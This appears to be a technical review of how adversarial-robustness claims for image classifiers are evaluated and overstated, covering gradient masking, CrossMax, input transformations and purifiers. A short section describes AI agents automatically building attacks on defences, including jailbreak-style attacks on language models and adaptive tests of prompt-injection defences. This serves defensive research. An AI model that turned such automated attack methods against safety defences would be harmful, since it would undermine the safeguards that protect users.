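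### A worked case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) adds several components to an ordinary image classifier. The system makes four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and alters each with random noise, small shifts, and slight changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all four copies together. Small extra classifiers make their own predictions from the network's intermediate layers. The system uses them because an attack on the final layer tends to leave the intermediate ones unaffected. When an attack changes the network's answer from dog to car, for example, the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog.

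A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. If classifier n gives class c the score Z, CrossMax computes

$$\hat{Z}_{n,c}=Z_{n,c}-\max_{c'}Z_{n,c'},\qquad \tilde{Z}_{n,c}=\hat{Z}_{n,c}-\max_{n'}\hat{Z}_{n',c},\qquad Y_c=\operatorname{median}_n\,\tilde{Z}_{n,c}$$

and answers with the class that has the highest Y. The two subtractions prevent any one classifier or class from dominating, and the median ignores outliers. For the classifiers inside a single network, the system uses the third-highest value instead of the median.

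CrossMax also interferes with gradients. Suppose three classifiers score a picture as cat or dog, with scores of (10, 4), (7, 5) and (3, 6). After both subtractions, the cat scores are 0, 0 and −3, and the dog scores are −6, −2 and 0. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the system answers "cat". If the attacker raises the first classifier's dog score from 4 to 7, the subtracted score rises from −6 to −3, but the median is still −2. The attacker has made real progress, but the gradient doesn't reflect it because the dog score depends only on the second classifier at this point.

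Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. With light adversarial training, they reported about 78%, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network. They used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, on 128 images. With so few images, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is larger than the 4.4-point lead. They also reported no result for the same network with adversarial training alone, so their results don't show how much the training and the additions each contributed.

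Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, tested the version without adversarial training. They showed that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions cause severe gradient masking. They then attacked it with standard adaptive techniques, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, so the original figure had overstated its accuracy under attack by at least 50 percentage points.

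The evaluation included no adversarially trained model, so it doesn't directly test the 78% claim. But most of the doubt it raises also applies to that claim. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results, light adversarial training raised the multi-resolution network's accuracy only from 41.44% to 46.88%. The other 31 points came from combining predictions with CrossMax.

### The attack can be wrong too

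The first version of Zhang's paper mistakenly reported an accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to a bug in the attack. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes added up. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and the total could reach 160/255. Zhang and a co-author, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the error within days, and the 11% comes from the corrected attack.

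Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, with classifiers on all 54 layers, and kept the changes within the budget. In this preliminary test, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%, compared with the 48% originally claimed. Both sides therefore agree that the defence loses most of its apparent robustness, but not on how much remains. Fort adds that some of the successful attacks also fooled people. At a lecture, most of the audience mistook an attacked picture of a house for a road and one of the sea for a mountain. However, they saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of classes.

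A simple check would have caught the bug. Before counting an attack as successful, a researcher can compare the final picture with the original and confirm that no colour value has moved by more than the budget. Researchers who publish their attacked pictures let anyone repeat this check. To test whether an attack is too weak, a researcher can alter the defended network so that an adversarial example is certain to exist near each picture. A sound attack should then find one for nearly every picture.

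### Why AutoAttack and RobustBench don't settle the matter

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence: models whose gradient with respect to the picture is zero, randomised models, and models that run an optimisation on each test picture. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that these restrictions keep a standardised evaluation accurate. The restrictions also exclude many of the layers that people want to add to adversarial training. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on an excluded defence and compare the result with the leaderboard, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did, but the comparison isn't fair.

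Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, showed how inaccurate AutoAttack can be. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changes the image. It uses no rounding or randomness, and it has a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients pass through. Yet it raised an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack from 0% to 88%. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% again, and Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, reduced it to 1%.

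Boytsov et al. then made the defence withstand the Square attack as well, by choosing one of three such models at random on every run. They repeated the experiment with adversarially trained classifiers and got the results below. The transfer attack creates its examples against the classifier alone and then tries them on the full system.

| Budget in adversarial training | One model, AutoAttack | One model, transfer | Random choice of three, AutoAttack | Random choice of three, transfer |
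|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The attacks in every row had a budget of 8/255. Under AutoAttack, choosing among three models seems to add between 19 and 50 points. Under the transfer attack, which takes far less work than designing a new attack, it adds at most 3 points, with margins of error of 3 to 4 points. Adversarial training made the apparent gain more misleading, because the gradient attacks did less damage to systems with adversarially trained classifiers than to those with ordinary ones.

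Two of Athalye's warning signs were present. The Square attack lowered the single models' accuracy much more than the gradient attacks did, and accuracy didn't reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount.

AutoAttack has a separate setting for randomised defences, but Boytsov and colleagues point out that this setting leaves out Square and uses only gradient attacks with EOT. A defence that both masks gradients and is random can therefore evade both settings. Boytsov and colleagues also ran Square, and the table includes it. When AutoAttack detects randomness under the standard setting, it only prints a warning, which users can easily miss.

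Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov et al. also adversarially trained three networks with different architectures and chose among them at random, without any front end. The networks' average accuracy under PGD was 52%. With the random choice, accuracy under PGD without EOT was 64%, an apparent gain of 12 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 47%.

AutoAttack can also give misleading results when researchers use it to make examples on one model and test them on another. Croce et al. found that AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails to find an adversarial example. It fails often against an adversarially trained network, so most of the supposedly attacked pictures are clean. For one defence that adapts its computation at test time, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%, apparently 7 points better than the 53.9% of the adversarially trained network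 alone. When they transferred the actual perturbations, including the unsuccessful ones, the accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below that of the network alone.

### A fair comparison

The first step is to report the accuracy of the adversarially trained network on its own beside that of the full system. Croce and colleagues did this for nine test-time defences and found that four of them weakened an already robust network, which they could not have seen from the full system's accuracy alone.

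The next test is to transfer attacks from that network to the full system, keeping the perturbation with the highest loss for each picture whether or not it fooled the network. An attacker can always do this, so the system's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy on these perturbed pictures. If that is no better than the network's own accuracy, the layer has added nothing and the evaluation can stop.

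If some gain remains, the researcher has to attack the whole system end to end, using BPDA for layers that shatter gradients and EOT for random ones. Croce et al. recommend also running attacks that use only the system's scores, such as Square, or only its final answer, such as RayS. An attack designed for the system should do more damage than a standard one. If it does less, the attack is badly designed, and the researcher should fix it before drawing any conclusion. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

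Computation time matters as well. The nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify a picture as the network they were protecting. If a system takes eight times as long, the natural comparison is with an adversarially trained network, or a group of them, that takes equally long. Without that comparison, a gain may only reflect the extra computation.

Sample size limits how small a gain one can detect. For an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 pictures, 4 with 500, and 0.9 with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Many claimed gains are only a few points. Testing both systems on the same pictures helps, because only the pictures on which they disagree affect the difference. For a randomised system, one also needs to know how many tries the attacker gets, because a picture that survives each try 90% of the time survives ten independent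 tries only 35% of the time.

A narrow error bar doesn't mean the attack was strong. *DIGN* (2026) presents a randomised defence whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.81% under a form of BPDA and 75.69% under Square, both give or take about half a point over three random seeds. Square averaged 20 predictions for every score, a sensible way to deal with the noise, and the agreement between two such different searches is somewhat reassuring. But the BPDA attack took only 20 steps, with the noise switched off during the search, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Agreement isn't decisive either, since in Boytsov's most misleading case accuracy was 92.4% after the gradient attacks and 90.8% after Square, when the true value was at most 18.2%.

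Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks proves it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) offers another check that uses probes introduced during training to test the worst case instead of the average. This check revealed systematic weaknesses in both empirical and certified defences that standard evaluation had missed.

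### How much of this can AI agents do?

Designing a separate attack for every defence takes expert time, which is one reason so many published evaluations are weak. In the preprint *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures and must return altered versions of the pictures within the budget. Carlini and colleagues counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

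The job had four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at that stage, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most of the losses came before the attacks began, from untidy code and layers with no usable gradient. The model never found the right fix when a defence's gradients pointed in unhelpful directions, which is a problem that an added layer tends to create. Each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4, far less than an expert's time.

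The final version of the paper, released a few months later, reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and all the agents together broke 37% and 87%. These models are now well over a year old, and later work suggests that agents have become much more useful for this purpose.

In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. One of them succeeded 100% of the time against an adversarially trained model, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of known attacks and tuning them. According to Croce and colleagues, adaptive attacks on image defences also consist mainly of known components, and the difficulty is choosing the right combination for each defence. *Claudini* proposes that automated attacks of this kind become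 the minimum standard for evaluating any defence.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automatic test of ten defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language-model agent will read. Five of the ten stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but only one of those five, Progent, remained effective when the test adapted its attacks to each defence.

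## Does transforming the input help an adversarially trained model?

Transforming the input usually doesn't help an adversarially trained model. Since 2017, researchers have combined adversarial training with encodings, random distortions and reconstruction methods, and most have reported large gains. Four of these combinations have since been tested against strong attacks designed for the full system. Three were weaker than adversarial training alone, and the fourth was only 1.4 points better. A fifth, which trains the network on several crops of each picture at once, may offer a modest real gain, but its designers measured the gain using only short attacks.

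Researchers can add an input transformation after adversarial training, or include it during training so that the network learns from attacks on the full system. Adding it afterwards mostly leaves robustness unchanged. Including it during training can increase or reduce robustness, depending on how good the training attacks are.

### Adding a transformation to a finished network

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299×299 picture to a random size below 331×331, then placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame and filled the rest with zeros. Each picture has 12,528 possible versions. They fed the result to an ImageNet network trained with ensemble adversarial training, a variant that uses single-step attacks made against several networks. They expected the training to stop single-step attacks and the random changes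 to stop multi-step ones.

The combination came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 contest, classifying 92.4% of attacked pictures correctly. Ensemble adversarial training alone came 56th, with 77.3%. But these scores are averages over many attacks, weak and strong (156 for the combination), so they don't show how well either system withstands the strongest attack.

In a stricter test, Xie and colleagues attacked 21 fixed versions of each picture together. Accuracy was still 86.1% under the stronger of their two multi-step attacks. An attacker doesn't need to attack all 12,528 versions, which they called "computationally impossible", because EOT draws a few random versions at each step. Using EOT with a budget of 8/255, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same random layers from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if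 the picture fooled the system ten times out of ten.

They didn't attack the version with adversarial training, which would probably do little better because ensemble adversarial training gives hardly any protection against multi-step attacks. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) measured the accuracy of a network trained this way at 69.15% under FGSM and 5.07% under a ten-step version of the same attack.

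The two multi-step attacks that Xie et al. used also overstated how well the random layers defend. Both attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to leave an image barely inside the wrong class, where almost any disturbance moves it back. Enlarging the attacked images by a single pixel raised accuracy from 1.8% to 99.6%. An attacker who makes the largest change allowed can push the image much further into the wrong class.

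Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, rounding colours to 3 bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation drops a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest picture that matches the rest. Quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs, so none of the attacker's pixels reach the network.

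Guo et al. compared three of these transformations with ensemble adversarial training. Under the ten-step attack, accuracy with the transformations was between 33% and 44%, compared with the 5.07% above. The comparison was uneven, because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but didn't know that the other networks' images would be transformed. When Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to account for the transformations, accuracy with the strongest one fell from over 60% to 0% at the smallest budget Guo et al. had considered.

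Guo et al. left combining input transformations with ensemble adversarial training to future work. They did combine transformations with each other, but this added only one or two points, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the transformations.

Mixup inference offers a cleaner test, because the network behind it is robust by itself. The system blends the picture x with 15 other pictures s, one at a time, and averages the network's scores for the blends:

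$$\tilde{x}_k = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k$$

This shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255, but it shrinks everything else in the picture by the same factor. The designers also hoped that a perturbation made for one picture would stop working once that picture had moved so far towards another.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested the blending defence on CIFAR-10. Without blending, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 42.5%. With blending, the defence's designers had reported 63.4% against a static attacker and about 57% against an adaptive one. The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the final perturbations, which helps little if each run has already failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step, using newly sampled pictures each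 time. Fifty steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, and they expected a longer attack to reduce it further. Blending therefore adds at most 1.4 points of robust accuracy and requires running the network 15 times per picture.

### Training through a thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed the way a picture enters the network. One theory of the time blamed adversarial examples on networks responding too linearly to their inputs, so that many tiny changes add up. Thermometer encoding breaks this up by replacing each colour value x, on a scale of 0 to 1, with a row of l ones and zeros:

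$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 is above the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so it becomes 1111110000. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can move this value anywhere from 0.629 to 0.691. That range contains no threshold, so the code can't change. But a value of 0.59 can rise to 0.621, which turns 1111100000 into 1111110000. If colour values are spread evenly, more than half lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to change their codes. The encoding therefore removes some small changes and makes others larger.

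A step function has no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack, LS-PGA, that works on the codes. They used seven steps of it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under LS-PGA was about 50% with the encoding alone and 79.16% with both the encoding and adversarial training. The best earlier defence reached 50.00%.

One result was a sign of gradient masking. Examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained network, without any access to the combined system, reduced that system's accuracy to 67%. The LS-PGA attack reduced accuracy less, despite using full access to the system.

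Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA, using a gradual version of it to compute the gradient:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

For 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. The positive entries are where the real code has 1s, but they increase with the colour value, so the attack has a gradient to follow.

Under this attack, accuracy was 0% with the encoding alone, 30% with the encoding and adversarial training combined, and about 50% with adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding to adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

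The loss of robustness came from training against a weak attack. LS-PGA found few of the examples that would have fooled the network, so the network had little chance to learn from them. Training an ordinary network with PGD exposes it to much stronger attacks, so it learns more.

### Training through random reconstruction

*ME-Net* (2019) describes a defence that deletes random pixels from an image and estimates them from the rest, treating the image as a matrix with a simple structure. The network trains on these reconstructions. When this defence is combined with adversarial training, the training attack is seven steps of PGD, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction, with a new random set of pixels deleted at each step.

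The reported results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the length of the attack.

| Attack steps | Adversarial training alone | With ME-Net (simplest version) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47.2% | 67.3% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 55.8% |
| 100 | 45.1% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 51.9% |

The ordinary network loses only 2 points between the first row and the last, so a seven-step attack on it finds nearly everything a longer attack would. The ME-Net version loses 15 points, so its training attack, which also had seven steps, must have missed many of the adversarial examples.

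The 1,000-step attack was still too weak because it didn't use EOT. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced an accuracy of about 50% with a 200-step version. When they added EOT by averaging the gradient over 40 random choices at every step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps an accuracy of over 40%.

They also looked at where ME-Net's robustness comes from. They took a network trained on reconstructed images without adversarial training, removed the deletion and reconstruction steps, and attacked the network directly. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network falls to about 0%. The full system kept 15%. So training on reconstructed images seems to make a network slightly robust, and deleting and reconstructing pixels at test time adds little.

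A more elaborate version of ME-Net, which fills in pixels using nuclear-norm minimisation, had the highest reported accuracy, 52.8%. Tramèr et al. had no adversarially trained copy of it to attack, and training one would have taken about ten years of processor time. Without adversarial training, this version had 13% accuracy under attack, about the same as the simpler version.

### Many random transformations at once

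A large, varied set of random transformations might be harder for an attacker to average over than a single one. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) chose transformations at random from a large pool and applied them one after another in random order. It reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier defences on ImageNet. NVIDIA gives the accuracy as 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. An accuracy 24 times lower is about 2.4%, so the ratio is large largely because the baseline is very weak.

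Raff and colleagues had already used BPDA to deal with missing gradients, training a small network to imitate each transformation and computing the gradient from the imitation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 pixels away, but cropping a 224×224 picture can move pixels much further. The networks had also been trained only on untouched pictures, but during an attack they receive pictures already changed by other transformations.

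The original code wasn't public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence with its designers' help. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 52.32% against an attack that used the imitation networks, 36.49% against one that treated every transformation as if it changed nothing, and 25.24% against one that used exact gradients wherever they existed and imitations elsewhere.

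Next they tried to build the strongest possible defence of this kind. They used 33 transformations, including noise, blur, colour changes, compression and rotation. They replaced those that lacked gradients with smooth substitutes, so all 33 had exact gradients. An automated search tuned how often and how strongly the system applied each one. The system transformed several copies of a picture differently and averaged the network's answers.

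The remaining obstacle for an attacker is noise, because every gradient comes from a few random copies. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where σ is the noise in the gradient. Once the noise term dominates, halving the noise helps as much as running four times as many steps. Attacks on neural networks aren't convex problems, but Sitawarin et al. found the same pattern, with less noisy attacks doing more damage.

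They reduced the noise by averaging the network's raw scores over the n copies before computing the loss, where ordinary EOT computes a loss for each copy and then averages:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x)),\qquad L=\max_{j\ne y}F_j-F_y$$

The attack succeeds when a wrong class j has a higher average score than the correct class y. It also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines several running averages of past gradients to choose each step.

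On Imagenette, the defence had 70.79% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 6.34% under the new attack. Accuracy was 23% with only the change to the running averages, and 51% with only the other two changes. It was 85.46% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, so anyone relying on that attack would have thought the defence very strong.

Sitawarin et al. then used the new attack for adversarial training and called the result AdvRT. The budgets in the table are 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

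| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| Random transformations alone | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Both (AdvRT) | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

The abstract describes AdvRT as "a large robustness gain". That gain is over the same transformations without adversarial training, and is 11.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Imagenette. Compared with adversarial training alone, AdvRT is 4.0 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 28.4 worse on Imagenette. The body of the paper more cautiously describes the 2.3-point gain as virtually no improvement.

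The training attack ran for 50 steps, about five times the usual number. But accuracy under the new attack levels off only after more than 1,000 steps, so the training attack stopped long before it had finished. The clean accuracies on Imagenette fit this explanation. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 17 points without the transformations. With them, it hardly changed the network, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

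AdvRT probably worked better on CIFAR-10 because the defence is easier to attack there. Ordinary EOT already reduced accuracy to 33.83%, close to the 29.91% reached by the new attack, so a short attack during training could find many of the examples that matter. Even so, the benefits of the transformations and adversarial training overlapped. The transformations raised an undefended network's accuracy from 0% to almost 30%, but an adversarially trained network did better without them.

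Training against a 1,000-step attack might produce a better result, but Sitawarin et al. lacked the computing resources to try it and thought it impractical for any realistic use.

### Training against several crops together

The best evidence in favour of transformations comes from a system without randomness or missing gradients. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, cut eight overlapping 28×28 crops from each CIFAR-10 picture, ran the same network on all of them and averaged the answers. The positions of the crops are fixed, so an ordinary gradient attack works on the full system. During training, the attack looks for one change δ that maximises the total loss over the whole set of crops $\mathcal{T}$:

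$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta,\,T(x+\delta),\,y)$$

The abstract reports gains over ordinary adversarial training of 2.5 percentage points on MNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on a restricted version of ImageNet. The detailed results show a rise from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 54.4% on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 gain is then 4.7 points, not 3.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the CIFAR-10 baseline as about 47.4%, which would make the gain 7 points. The ImageNet result, a rise from 92.75% to 93.85%, comes from a mild attack that lowered the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained network by only 4 points.

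The improvement seems to come mainly from the joint attack. When Yao and colleagues attacked each crop separately during training on MNIST, accuracy was 93.4%, almost the same as without crops. Averaging the answers contributes much less. On CIFAR-10, the trained network's accuracy was 52.6% to 54.1% on any single crop and 54.4% on all eight together.

Most of the CIFAR-10 figures come from a seven-step PGD attack with the same settings as the training attack, which favours the defence. With 20 steps, accuracy was 50.3%. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their own network with 20 steps, so a gain of about 4.5 points seems to remain under the longer attack, although the two figures come from separate evaluations.

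Yao et al. also looked for gradient masking and found no sign of it. Their system was more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained network under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. It was 69.5% accurate on examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained network, so direct attacks worked better than transferred ones, as expected when gradients aren't masked. These checks are reassuring, but they predate AutoAttack, and an attack with more steps and several kinds of loss would probably lower both systems' scores.

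The comparison also doesn't account for the extra computation. Eight crops contain about six times as many pixels as the original picture, so training and classification both take roughly six times as much computation. With only one crop, accuracy was 45.1%, lower than without cropping. The 4.5 points are plausibly a real gain from the crops, but Yao et al. didn't compare this result with ordinary adversarial training using the same amount of computation.

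### The combinations compared

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 unless the first column names another dataset. The last column gives results under the strongest attack on the full system, and a dash means that none of these studies reports the figure.

| Transformation | Adversarial training alone | Combination as claimed | Combination under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
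| Thermometer encoding | about 50% | 79.16% | 30% |
| ME-Net, simplest version | over 40% | 51.9% | 32% |
| ME-Net, nuclear-norm version | 45.0% | 52.8% | – |
| Mixup inference | 42.5% | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Random transformations (AdvRT) | 45.30% | – | 41.30% |
| Random transformations (AdvRT), Imagenette, 16/255 | 37.10% | – | 8.68% |
| Eight crops with a joint training attack | 49.7% (7 steps), 45.8% (20 steps, separate test) | 54.4% (7 steps) | 50.3% (20 steps, designers' own test) |
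| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet contest | 77.3% | 92.4% | – (0% on an ordinary network) |

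## Does cleaning the input or adapting the model at test time help?

Unlike compression and resizing, which treat every picture the same way, purification and test-time adaptation compute a separate correction for each picture, usually with a generative model or an optimisation that runs during classification. Under strong attacks, some of these methods make an ordinary classifier moderately robust, but none has clearly improved a well-trained robust one. The reported gains are large for two newer designs, CARSO and AToP, but the evidence for both comes from their designers' own attacks.

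### Why the two approaches seem to fit together

A purifier changes the picture and leaves the classifier alone. Many purifiers use the attacker's own algorithm for the opposite purpose. They take several gradient steps to find a small correction δ that makes the picture x look more normal by some measure L_aux, and then pass the corrected picture to the classifier f:

$$\delta^{*}\approx\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_d} L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta),\qquad \text{answer}=f(x+\delta^{*})$$

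Here ε_d is the largest correction the defender allows. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier's weights or internal signals while it processes an image, without changing the image.

Neither method requires retraining, so either can be added to an adversarially trained network. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, purification should work independently of any robustness the classifier already has. It might also defend against attacks that adversarial training misses, because a purifier trained only on clean images isn't specialised for one kind of attack.

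*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that seem to support this. A network trained against L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 49.0% against those attacks, 19.2% against L2 attacks, and 4.8% against attacks that bend the picture slightly instead of recolouring it. For an ordinary network behind DiffPure, a purifier described below, the figures were 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. But later attacks on DiffPure did far more damage. An attacker can treat the purifier and the classifier as one system, and a purifier trained without attacks hasn't learned to resist one aimed at it.

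### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend (Song and colleagues, 2018) assumes that adversarial examples are improbable pictures. It uses PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates how likely each pixel value is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend replaces each value in turn with the most probable one within the budget.

The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. It dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish over such a long computation and take too much computation to obtain. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with BPDA, which skips the purifier when computing the gradient, and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network and found that the combination was no more robust than the network alone.

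Their attack on a similar purifier, Defense-GAN, casts doubt on the assumption. Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and replaces each input with the closest picture G can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over z and found pictures of handwritten digits that were close to the originals but fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier would return these pictures unchanged, since G can already produce them, so its robust accuracy would be 0%.

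The real purifier finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors sometimes turn an adversarial example into a harmless picture by accident. A BPDA attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining robustness came from these errors, so a more accurate purifier might have been easier to attack.

### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues re-tested seven methods that purify the input and two that adapt the model. Five of the nine were added to a classifier that was already robust, so their results show directly whether the addition helps. All results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the time to classify an image is given relative to the classifier alone.

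| Defence | What it does at test time | Cost | Claimed | Classifier alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the network's features through an equation designed to settle at stable points | 2× | 57.76% | 53.9% | 52.2% |
| HD | Moves the picture to raise the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.70% | 63.0% | 61.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Moves the picture to raise confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
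| AID-Purifier | Moves the picture until a second network finds it less suspicious | 40× | 52.65% | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| Contrastive purifier | Moves the picture until altered copies of it look alike to the network | 407× | 63.83% | 59.4% | 58.4% |

None of the five methods scored higher than its classifier alone, and four scored lower. Most of the losses are small for tests on about 1,000 pictures, so the evidence that the methods don't help is stronger than the evidence that they hurt. HD, for instance, lowered one classifier's score by 2 points but left two others almost unchanged, with one staying at 59.2% and the other going from 45.0% to 45.2%.

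The anti-adversary layer could not have helped, because it changes the picture to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives. If an attack has fooled the classifier, the layer only reinforces the mistake. The claimed 79.2% accuracy arose because the classifier was highly confident on nearly all inputs, which gives attacks that rely on gradients or scores little information to use. The 66.6% in the table comes from RayS, an attack that needs only the classifier's final answer. When Croce and colleagues made adversarial examples against the classifier alone, accuracy was 63.7% with or without the layer.

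AID-Purifier did the clearest damage. It uses a second network trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, and changes each picture so that this network rates it as less likely to be attacked. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 56.0% against attacks made for the classifier alone, an apparent gain of almost 7 points, but a direct attack on the system reduced it to 43.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 23.3% for the classifier alone and 18.2% with the purifier. One likely reason is that the purifier also changes the picture, so an attacker who can predict those changes can use them to push the picture further than the perturbation budget allows.

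The same purifier did help on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or 25.0% under a longer attack. But the classifier was unusually weak for an adversarially trained one. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training without a purifier.

The contrastive purifier compares each picture with others in the same batch, and the attacker in the main test could alter the whole batch. To test whether this was unfair, Croce and colleagues built a version that hid the comparison pictures from the attacker. This version still did no better than the classifier alone, even against attacks made without knowledge of the purifier. SODEF also failed with a much larger classifier. Its designers had reported a rise from 66.56% to 71.28%, but the stronger tests gave 64.20%.

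The other four defences used base classifiers with little or no robustness, so even a real gain would be weak evidence about the effect of adding the defence to adversarial training. One, which adjusts the network's internal signals, had 5.6% accuracy at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Another, ATLD+, raised its classifier's accuracy from 7.7% to 12.6%, although its designers had claimed 65.07%.

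A third, SOAP, takes 518 times as long to run as its classifier alone because it tries 11 correction sizes with five gradient steps each. The BPDA attack normally uses only the gradient at the final purified picture. Croce and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at all the intermediate pictures, which pushed all of them towards a wrong answer and reduced SOAP's accuracy from a claimed 51.02% to 3.7%.

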